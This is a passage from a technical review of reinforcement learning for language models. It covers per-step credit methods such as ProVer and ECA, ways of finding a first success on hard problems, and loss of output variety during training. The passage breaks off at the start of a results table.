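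Suppose two of the eight original attempts succeeded. ProVer uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight new attempts that start before the segment succeed, and five of eight that start after it do, the bonus is 0.375. Tokens inside the segment then get an advantage of 1.125, while the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

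Eight attempts give a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is one half both before and after the segment, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.25. Because ProVer ignores negative differences, this useless segment still earns a bonus about 40% of the time, and its average bonus is 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The paper's controls are unusually informative. One gave GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used. Another replaced the judge's choice with a random segment but kept the test. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, with SearchQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, as the third task:

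| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Random segment, then tested | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Judge's scores used directly | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

The gain came from testing well-chosen segments. Extra attempts alone did not help, and testing random segments did not help on average. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the segments chosen by the judge passed the test, compared with 19.5% of random ones. Using the judge's assessments directly as credit was better than GRPO but worse on average than ProVer, which uses the judge only to choose which segments to test. GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, produced a weaker agent than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks.

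ProVer generated only 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, because few groups had the right number of successes. Useful steps in failed attempts get no bonus, and the model learns nothing from groups without a success.

### Credit for evidence when every attempt fails

A search agent can answer a question correctly without support from the documents it retrieved. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) found that training with outcome rewards raised a search agent's accuracy on all seven question sets. But on Bamboogle, one of the seven, the share of correct answers supported by the retrieved documents fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. When the model answers correctly from memory, an outcome reward also reinforces the useless searches that came before the answer.

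*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ECA, which scores the documents an agent retrieves. After each search, a frozen copy of the current model receives the question and all the documents found so far, but none of the agent's reasoning or search queries. The score is the average log-probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the correct answer. Because the copy doesn't see the agent's own words, the agent can't raise the score by hinting at an answer.

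In the main version of ECA, a search's raw credit is the score after the last search minus the score just before the search in question, divided by 6. One of the paper's examples starts at −8 and has three searches:

| Search | Score before | Score after | Raw credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, finds a useful document | −8 | −4 | (−7 + 8)/6 = +0.17 |
| Second, finds a misleading one | −4 | −7 | (−7 + 4)/6 = −0.50 |
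| Third, finds nothing new | −7 | −7 | 0 |

ECA compares each credit with those of four other attempts at the same question and adds a tenth of the result to the ordinary advantage. This changes the advantage by at most 0.2, and only for the search and the reasoning that led to it. A search that returns nothing new can't receive a positive correction. Unlike the protected rewards of the shaping theorem, the evidence score does not drop to zero at the end of the attempt, so good evidence gets credit even when the final answer is wrong.

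This matters most when all eight attempts at a question fail. With a 3-billion-parameter model, all eight failed on 3,285 of the 8,192 training questions, or 40%. GRPO provides no learning signal for these groups, whereas ECA provided one for 97.8% of them. But a signal alone was not enough to beat GRPO. A variant that credited only the search query, and not the reasoning before it, provided a signal for 98.0% of the failed groups, yet the trained agent scored 35.3%, compared with 37.2% for GRPO.

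The full ECA method scored 38.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model. With the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 42.6%, compared with 37.8% for GRPO and 41.1% for GiGPO. RLOO, which like GRPO gives one score to the whole attempt but uses the average of the other attempts as its baseline, reached 40.6% with the larger model. More than half of ECA's lead over GRPO could therefore be achieved without crediting individual searches. A more specific sign that the credit worked is that the smaller model issued a duplicate query on 25% of questions after ECA, compared with 42% after GRPO.

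ECA needs a known answer and documents that can make that answer more likely. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes a more general approach and uses a model to estimate the probability that each step made progress. In one ALFWorld group where all eight attempts failed, reaching and opening the fridge and picking up the potato scored high, while attempted actions that had no effect scored near zero. These scores can distinguish between steps even when every attempt has the same outcome, but they are a model's predictions, so they carry the risks of any learned process reward.

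### How good the evidence is

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit methods, a fixed but not random selection. Almost all of them, 40, compared their method with one that scores whole attempts, and 39 tested what happens without the new credit rule. The reporting on compute and chance was worse:

| What the papers documented | Number of papers (of 42) |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, data and training budget for the comparison | 19 |
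| Only some of these the same | 21 |
| A measured figure for the method's own overhead | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of a single trained model only | 7 |
| No information on uncertainty | 21 |

Repeating the evaluation shows how much a trained model's score varies, but not whether training again would produce an equally good model. The GiGPO and HCAPO papers average over three seeds. ProVer's figures average three evaluations, so its lead could be partly due to a lucky training run. ECA's main results include no measure of spread.

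Results for the same method also vary a lot between papers. GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld in its own paper. When Jung and colleagues tried it on a newer model, it beat GRPO by only 3 points on ALFWorld and lost by 5 points on WebShop. On the seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO averages 47.2% in the HCAPO paper's table and 41.1% in the rerun by Wang and colleagues. Most of that difference comes from Bamboogle, where the scores are 68.9% and 39.2%. A lead of one or two points over a number copied from another paper is therefore very weak evidence that a new method is better.

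### From simulated kitchens to software

According to Zhang, researchers have tested credit methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. ECA's agents made at most three searches before they answered. The models in the four experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld has become too easy to show much improvement, since plain GRPO already reaches 94% there with a 4-billion-parameter model.

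GiGPO looks the least likely to carry over to programming tasks, because it needs repeated states. Agents in a simulated kitchen keep returning to the same fridge, but two agents that have edited a program differently may never be in the same state again. Looser matching would find more repeats, but it would also compare situations that differ in ways that matter. HCAPO doesn't need repeated states, and a larger model may be better at judging its own actions. But knowing that all tests passed may be little help in working out which of sixty commands was decisive.

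ProVer can work wherever the trainer can save and reload the environment, which is easier for a program in a container than for a live website. If each restart runs for half the length of a full attempt, testing one segment takes as much generation as the original group of eight attempts, or about a million tokens at 131,000 tokens per attempt. A four-turn segment also covers only 6% of a 64-turn software attempt, compared with over a quarter of the longest WebShop attempt, which has 15 turns. ECA would need something to replace the known answer, and a bug often has many valid fixes. Wang and colleagues have not tried it on code.

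The more direct evidence on software tasks concerns critics, such as the one used to train GLM-5.2, where the measured gain was under three points. Zhang expects finer credit to justify a larger share of the compute budget as attempts grow longer, but found no systematic comparison of finer credit with running more attempts. Jung and colleagues' test with extra attempts is a partial comparison, but it covered only short tasks.

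## Finding a first success

Most credit assignment methods need at least one attempt that went better than the others. If a model fails a task every time, an outcome reward gives these methods no credit to assign. The model first has to come across a solution through exploration.

Exploration means gathering experience that could improve the policy. Acting at random is one way to explore, but it's not the only way, and it doesn't always work. For example, a gambler learns almost nothing by tossing a coin to choose between two thoroughly tested slot machines, but may learn a lot by deliberately playing an untested one.

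### Why the classic tools fail in text

The simplest tool is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Optimism under uncertainty is more selective. The learner treats a rarely tried action as if it might be very good, for example by ranking actions by

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of actions taken so far and n is how often the learner has taken this one. Suppose a gambler has played one machine 20 times and won ten times, and has played a better machine once and lost. The scores are 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 and 0 + 2.47 = 2.47, so the gambler tries the better machine again.

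In games with many states, researchers add novelty bonuses, such as an extra reward of 1/√N for reaching a state the learner has visited N times. Another method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of promising states and returns to them before trying anything new. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that random actions and optimism often work poorly when there are very many states, and text is an extreme case.

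If a trainer replaced each token with a random one 1% of the time, only about 0.7% of 500-token responses would contain no random token, and most of the 151,936 tokens in Beam's vocabulary are nonsense at any given point in a proof. Counting states doesn't work either, because nearly every text longer than a few sentences is new. N is therefore 1 almost everywhere, and the bonus simply rewards writing more.

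Language models explore by sampling from their own probabilities, which keeps the text sensible but rarely produces anything to which the model assigns a low probability. A trainer can widen the sampling with an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for spreading probability across more tokens, or with looser clipping, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. *POPE: Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, a 2026 paper, tested both. According to notes on the paper, both changes raised entropy to very large values and made training unstable, but the models solved about as many hard problems as they did without them.

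### What pretraining provides

A learner that starts with no knowledge needs a lot of experience. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) trained a small network from scratch to play a game of crafting and dungeon fights. The network needed 20 billion steps to reach 71% of the maximum score.

Pretraining replaces much of this search, because a model that has learned to predict worked solutions makes sensible attempts from the start. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining this takes by applying reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints of a model they pretrained. Their project page, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, reports that after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. Llama 3, by comparison, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

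Even models with far more pretraining fail to solve some problems. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found 41 that none of them solved in 1,024 attempts. Success may still be possible, because after n failures in a row, any pass rate up to about 3/n (here 0.3%) is plausible.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

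pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.001, sixteen attempts contain a success 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6% of the time. An even chance takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or about 693 attempts.

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 81% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 6,930 |

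If each attempt has 23,000 tokens, as DeepSeek-R1's did on a hard competition, 693 attempts come to about 16 million tokens.

Until an attempt succeeds, the rewards give GRPO no learning signal, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. The only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if there is one, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A critic hardly helps, because even an exact one gives a failed attempt an advantage of only −0.001 when the pass rate is 0.001.

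*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, or about 7%. Prakash and Buvanesh point out that reinforcement learning on language models relies on a seldom-stated assumption that the model already has a reasonable chance of solving the task.

### The Matthew effect

An average score can hide what happens to the hardest problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 on mathematics, and its average score on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 rose. Noukhovitch then grouped the questions by how the model had done before training. The hard group contained the questions it had failed in all 32 attempts, and the medium and easy groups each contained half of the rest.

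| Group | Average pass rate before training | Change during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0% | Most still failed in all 32 attempts at the end |
| Medium | 3.8% | Improved |
| Easy | 22.7% | Improved drastically and supplied most of the overall gain |

Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much are given more. Thirty questions are a small sample, and a question with a true pass rate of 2% has about an even chance of ending up in the hard group. The pattern is still informative, because the model did not train on these questions. If practice on other problems had prepared it well for the hardest ones, its pass rate on them should have risen too.

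Part of the cause lies in the policy gradient itself. For a single problem with a pass-or-fail reward, the expected update is

∇p = p × E[ ∇log p(τ) | success ]

so it shrinks in proportion to the pass rate. Suppose one adjustable number z controls the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of p is then p(1 − p). An update moves z in proportion to that slope, which changes p in proportion to the slope squared. At a pass rate of 22.7% the square is 0.031, and at 3.8% it is 0.0013, so the easier problem improves about 23 times as fast. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this to about 10 times. A real model shares its parameters among all problems, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

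Measurements in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) show a similar pattern. On problems the model had solved one to six times out of eight, its success rate rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next time they came up in training. On problems at the two ends of the range, it rose by 2 to 5 points.

Training may also make a model worse at hard problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that training reinforced correct solutions that were already likely and suppressed some that were unlikely. It attributes this to the model learning only from its own samples. Its remedy was to train on problems with a low chance of success, which raised pass@k. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model. Pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model could not solve, but the model forgot how to solve easier ones, and overall pass@128 fell.

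### Spending more attempts on unsolved problems

Noukhovitch's remedy, Never Give Up, is to keep attempting the hard problems instead of moving on. This follows from the table of attempts above, since several hundred attempts may be enough where sixteen are too few.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) takes a similar approach. It samples each problem in rounds and stops once it has enough correct attempts, so hard problems get more of the budget. Accuracy rose by 36.7 points on training problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and by 39.4 points on those it had solved up to a fifth of the time. However, the researchers had chosen these problems because they had one or two successes in 16 earlier attempts. The model could therefore sometimes solve even the hardest group, and the result doesn't show what happens when the pass rate is 0.001 or lower.

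At such rates, extra attempts use up a budget quickly. With 6,930 attempts, a trainer could make 693 on each of ten problems with a pass rate of 0.001 and expect a first success on about five. The same budget would cover 866 groups of eight attempts on problems with a pass rate of 25%, and about 780 of those groups would contain both successes and failures. Attempts gathered over several rounds also become outdated as the policy changes. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that once the number of samples is large enough, further sampling rarely solves new problems.

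According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard problems often stay unsolved for many rounds and then abruptly become solvable. One would expect this if each success makes the next one more likely.

But a first success is not always enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which the model hardly improved, even though it sometimes solved them. Training on these problems alone, with 64 attempts per group, brought no meaningful gain, and training on correct solutions did not close the gap to other problems. A reply, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), found that the model does improve on such problems, but at about a third of the normal rate. It also showed that between 74 and 228 problems counted as "unlearnable", depending on how one combines the measurements. The slow learning seems real, but nobody has explained it yet.

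Success on one hard problem may also do little for the others. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, returning to 60 of 353 hard training problems raised the model's pass rate on those 60 from 10% to 28%, but performance did not improve on the other 293 or on a separate test set. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent training runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems. Chance discoveries would differ from run to run, so luck in finding a first success is probably not the main factor in which problems a model learns.

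### Easier problems first

A trainer can also order problems by difficulty, which assumes that practice on easier problems raises the pass rate on harder ones. *LADDER* (2025) tested this on integrals by having a model generate simpler variants of each problem and train on those. Performance rose quickly over about 250 rounds and then leveled off. With the same settings but no variants, it never exceeded 3% and fell to 0% within 30 rounds.

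Easier problems probably help only if they involve the same kind of difficulty as the hard ones. According to the notes on *POPE*, mixing ordinary easy problems into a set of hard ones did not make the hard ones solvable. Even closely related problems sometimes fail to help. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, models learned subproblems of the problems they had been unable to learn, but did not get better at the original problems.

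*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that a model could not solve unaided and added a related, simpler subproblem to each prompt. The model then solved 78 of them at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. It could evidently carry out most of the necessary steps but did not find them without help.

A milder form of ordering picks problems by their estimated pass rate. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) predicted these rates from earlier results, which made training on Countdown, a number puzzle, 1.8 times as fast as with random selection. This avoids wasted attempts, but it skips unsolved problems until the model improves enough to solve them sometimes.

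### Revealing part of a solution

A trainer who has a solution to a problem can start the model partway through it. Suppose the model's pass rate on a problem is 0.001 and the two halves of the solution are equally hard. The model then gets through each half with probability √0.001, or 3.2%. If the trainer supplies the first half, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts rises from 1.6% to about 40%.

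Training with hints can also help the model when the hint is gone. Once the model reliably finishes from the halfway point, an unaided attempt only has to get that far, which it does 3.2% of the time. *POPE* uses the beginnings of human or other known solutions in this way. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives much the same explanation and notes the method's main limit, which is that the trainer needs problems with known solutions, and these are expensive in some fields.

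*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tested hints in a simulation where each hard problem required four difficult decisions. After three passes through the data, plain GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy problems and 0.0% of the hard ones. A model trained with hints that adapted to its progress solved 99.5% of the hard problems without hints at test time. Each run used an average of only 7.4 successful hinted responses, which was enough because the same difficult decisions recurred in many problems.

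Real problems may share much less. *What Outcome RL Buys* provided a stronger model's derivation for some hard problems. The pass rate on those problems rose from 12% to 59%, but the pass rate on similar problems did not improve. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids the need for a stronger model by having the model write its own hints for problems it never solves.

### Branching and novelty bonuses in text

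Zheng and colleagues adapted Go-Explore to text. In their method, FR3E, the model writes a solution, and the trainer finds the tokens where its entropy was highest. These are places where the model could easily have continued differently. The trainer restarts the model several times from each one and records the share of correct continuations. It then multiplies the advantages there by

exp(−(V_j − V_{j−1}))

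where V_j is the share at the current branching point and V_{j−1} the share at the one before. If the share rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the updates shrink by 22%, which keeps the model from settling too early on one approach. If the share falls from 0.25 to 0, they grow by 28%.

Zheng and colleagues report more stable training, more problems on which every attempt succeeded and fewer on which every attempt failed. The method assumes that the decisive choice comes where the model is uncertain, so it may miss errors the model makes confidently. It also discards any problem on which all the initial attempts earn the same reward, so it looks for better routes on problems the model sometimes solves but doesn't search for a first success when every initial attempt fails.

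Novelty bonuses could in principle help with the rest, if the trainer counts something coarser than exact wording. Suppose eight attempts at a problem are all wrong, and six give the answer 12, one gives 15 and one gives 40. If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of attempts that gave the same answer, each 12 gets 0.41 and the other two get 1. The advantages are then no longer all zero, and the model moves away from 12. But the bonus doesn't show whether 15 or 40 is progress towards a correct solution, and a proof has no short answer to count. A trainer could instead reward differences in meaning, but this assumes that unusual solutions are promising.

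### Does training need exploration yet?

Developers also raise low pass rates before reinforcement learning starts by using mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on data that resembles the tasks to come, such as worked reasoning or records of agents using tools. Raising a pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success from 693 to 69. Lambert calls mid-training crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. Bansal and colleagues found that, on harder problems, the choice of pretraining data mattered more for later reinforcement learning than model size did.

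This success has led some to argue that language models do not yet need to explore. In older reinforcement learning, a poor policy collected poor data, learned little from it and got stuck. Pretraining breaks this loop because its data comes from people's work and covers a vast range of approaches. If the model still never succeeds at a task, a developer can improve the mid-training data instead of the search method. On this view, exploration in general remains unsolved, but training can do without it for now.

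That is a fair account of much current practice. Reflection chose tasks that Beam could already solve sometimes, and the classic exploration methods in *POPE* failed where partial solutions worked. But choosing tasks this way doesn't solve the problem of finding first successes, and Noukhovitch's hard group shows that gains on solvable problems don't solve it either. In the simulation with hints, a few successes made the difference between 0.0% and 99.5%, so a method that found them unaided would be very valuable.

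To supply mid-training data or partial solutions, a person or a stronger model must already have solved the problem or one much like it. For a problem that nobody has solved, a trainer may have a way to check an answer but no solution to show the model, which has to find the first success itself.

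## Loss of variety during training

A model that has to find its first success by itself needs to make varied attempts, but reinforcement learning tends to make them less varied. After enough training, eight attempts at a problem may all be nearly the same solution. If that solution is wrong, they provide no learning signal.

### Entropy, wording and method

The usual measure of variety is token entropy. At a point s in the text, it is

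H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

summed over all possible next tokens a. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06, and it reaches zero when the model always writes the same token. Trainers usually track the average over all tokens in all attempts.

This average treats a choice of words and a choice of method alike. Suppose a model opens its solutions with "First" or "Let's", each half the time, and then uses algebra or geometry, also half the time each. Training it to always write "First" removes 0.69 nats of entropy, and so does training it to always use algebra, but only the second change loses a method. In a 500-token solution, either change lowers the average by only 0.0014 nats, too little to notice next to Beam's average of 0.37 to 0.50. The average could even rise while the model lost a method, if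 its wording became more varied.

### Why training lowers entropy

Raising the probability of a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution, and raising the probability of an unlikely one spreads it out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, expressed this as a formula. For a small policy-gradient update of size η,

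change in H(s) ≈ −η Cov( log π(a | s), π(a | s) A(s, a) )

where the covariance is taken over actions sampled from the policy. It is positive when likely actions also tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls.

Suppose a model chooses algebra 80% of the time and succeeds with it 60% of the time, while geometry succeeds 40% of the time. The covariance is +0.014, so entropy falls. If the two success rates are swapped, the covariance is −0.014 and entropy rises until geometry becomes the more common choice. The first case is more common because a pretrained model's most likely choice is usually a good one. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems.

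Variety also shrinks among methods that work equally well. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pass-or-fail reward does not favor one correct solution over another, but the more common solution gets more reinforcement because the model produces it more often. For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Suppose also that each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score and that training follows the average policy gradient. Method B starts with 25% of the correct attempts. Its share falls to 11% by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 4% at a pass rate of 99%.

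### A curve relating entropy to performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. They fitted the relation between the two with

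R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is the score on test problems and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 70, the score is 37 at an entropy of 0.5, 48 at 0.1 and 50 at zero. The last figure is a ceiling, because the model has no entropy left to lose. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the final score with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

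The curve is useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence that models must lose entropy to improve. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this directly and found that their model could improve just as much without losing entropy. They used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising to a final 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus. Over five mathematics benchmarks the two runs were almost equal, at 45.4% and 45.0%, so keeping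 the entropy brought little extra accuracy.

### Why entropy bonuses often fail

An entropy bonus adds αH to the training objective, where H is the policy's entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. Cui and colleagues found that α values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not beat the other methods.

Bonuses can also make a model perform much worse. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus with α = 0.002 to GRPO. This lowered the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.6% to 23.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 57.4% to 50.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

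Their explanation is that the bonus raises the probability of irrelevant tokens, such as "cost" in the middle of a proof, along with useful ones. The model sometimes sampled the word "wait" at points where the entropy exceeded 10 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 tokens. The bonus is largest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so it rewards nonsense as much as a new approach.

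*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that tokens count for more where the model is uncertain, and reports better reasoning. But a larger advantage amplifies any change already under way. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that once entropy was falling, this method made it fall faster. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the method ended with slightly less entropy than plain GRPO (0.017 against 0.018), yet its average accuracy of 45.5% was among the highest of about 20 variants.

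### Letting unlikely tokens rise faster

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises PPO's upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. With the 20% limit, if a token starts a round with a probability of 0.01, the training objective stops encouraging increases once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper limit holds back only the unlikely token. If a token reached its limit in every round, it would take 16 rounds with *DAPO*'s limit to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22.

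This change raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, and the full recipe that included it raised the score from 30% to 50%. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the change left entropy at 0.54 instead of 0.018. Average pass@64 in mathematics was 73.8%, compared with 71.3% for plain GRPO, but single-attempt accuracy was a point lower. Cui and colleagues saw early gains from the same change, followed by instability and declining performance.

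The lower limit has the opposite effect. It stops training from lowering the probability of unlikely tokens any further, so loosening it speeds up the loss of entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusted both limits and found that entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

Neither limit has any effect if the trainer updates the model only once on each batch of fresh attempts, because the old and new probabilities are equal when the trainer computes the update. Huang and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% when trained this way with plain GRPO, and 56.2% when trained with *DAPO*'s clipping and eight updates per batch. Reusing attempts may therefore cause part of the problem that the higher limit addresses.

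### Acting on selected tokens

A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the covariance in the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The average was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small random sample of the high-covariance tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. On seven benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gains were only about two points with 7 billion parameters.

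It is less clear that choosing tokens by covariance matters. Jin and colleagues ignored a random subset of the tokens with positive advantages and got nearly the same average accuracy as with Clip-Cov (44.9% and 45.0%), though Clip-Cov had a higher pass@64. Clip-Cov has also had mixed results in long runs. *What Broke & Why* reports that, after several other remedies had failed, Clip-Cov kept an agent's entropy in a band that drifted slowly from 0.73 to 0.64. In another experiment, described below, a model trained with Clip-Cov collapsed.

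Lp-Reg, a method from Huang and colleagues, protects some unlikely tokens, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Training makes these words less likely whenever they appear in failed attempts, and they gradually become rare except where the model is already certain to use them. Lp-Reg first removes every token whose probability is below 2% of the most likely token's. If "so" has a probability of 0.93, "wait" 0.06 and "cost" 0.01, the cutoff is 0.019, so only "cost" is removed. The method then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and adds a KL penalty that grows sharply if the policy's probability for any remaining token approaches zero. The penalty applies only where the sampled token was among the least likely 0.5% to 1% in the batch, passed the filter and had a negative advantage.

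Lp-Reg scored 60.2% with the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.5% for the next best method, and led by one point with the 32-billion-parameter model. Without the filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. Huang and colleagues also trained the larger model with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours, and training remained stable. They stopped the other methods at about 800 steps or when training collapsed, so the results don't show how much better Lp-Reg is than they are at 3,000 steps.

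STEER, the method of Hao and colleagues, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy. The estimate depends on clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at that point. The direction of the change follows from two of these:

| Token | In a correct attempt | In a wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

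STEER multiplies each token's update by

exp(−α |Ω| / max |Ω|)

where Ω is the predicted change and the maximum is over the batch. Here α sets the smallest weight, which is 0.7 in the experiments. The method damps large rises as well as large falls.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, STEER averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for Clip-Cov and 44.2% for GRPO. On programming tasks, it beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points. These main results are averages of two training runs, which is better than the single run common in this research, but small differences remain uncertain. STEER's predictions are far from exact, with a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured changes, but the shortcut in Clip-Cov, which compares each token with the batch average, had a correlation of 0.05 or less.

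### Temperature and rewards for a set of attempts

A trainer can also change the sampling temperature, T, which replaces each probability π with π^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At a temperature of 1.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.19. A temperature schedule raises T as entropy falls, to keep attempts varied. Like an entropy bonus, this also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. If the trainer also uses the flattened probabilities to compute the update, training can cancel the effect by sharpening the original probabilities. d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature at which trained models generated answers, which produced more distinct correct solutions but sometimes lowered accuracy.

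*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) changes the reward instead. It rewards a set of k attempts if at least one succeeds. For one problem with pass rate p, the gradient of this objective is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

With k = 8, the factor multiplying ∇p is 3.8 at a pass rate of 10% and 0.06 at 50%. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops raising the pass rate on problems the model solves half the time, before the model has converged on a single solution.

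The objective also favors variety when the model can't tell which method will work. Suppose algebra works on 60% of similar-looking problems and geometry on the other 40%. If the model always uses algebra, single attempts succeed 60% of the time, which is the highest possible rate. If it uses each method half the time, single attempts succeed only 50% of the time, but at least one of eight succeeds 99.6% of the time. *Pass@k Training* reports that the greater variety later improved single attempts too. But the reward gives no credit for a second correct method on a problem where the first already works, because one success in the set is enough.

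### Correct attempts and wrong ones

In November 2026 Yu, Li and Wu, in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argued that high total entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good training. Average token entropy is a mixture:

H = p H₊ + (1 − p) H₋

where p is the pass rate, H₊ is the entropy on correct attempts and H₋ is the entropy on wrong ones. Suppose H₊ is 0.2 and H₋ is 0.6. If the pass rate rises from 25% to 75%, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although neither kind of attempt has become less varied. The model simply fails less often.

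Wrong attempts tend to have higher entropy than correct ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problems. The difference appeared in all 12 comparisons and was clear in ten.

They reserve the term "harmful collapse" for a loss of distinct correct methods that comes with lower coverage at large k or weaker results on new kinds of problem. To measure the loss, they had a model group valid solutions by method, checked the grouping against human judgments, and calculated an effective number of methods, the exponential of the entropy over methods. Two equally common methods count as 2, while a split of 90% and 10% counts as 1.38. These are some of the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

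| Training method | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 pass@64 | Effective number of methods kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
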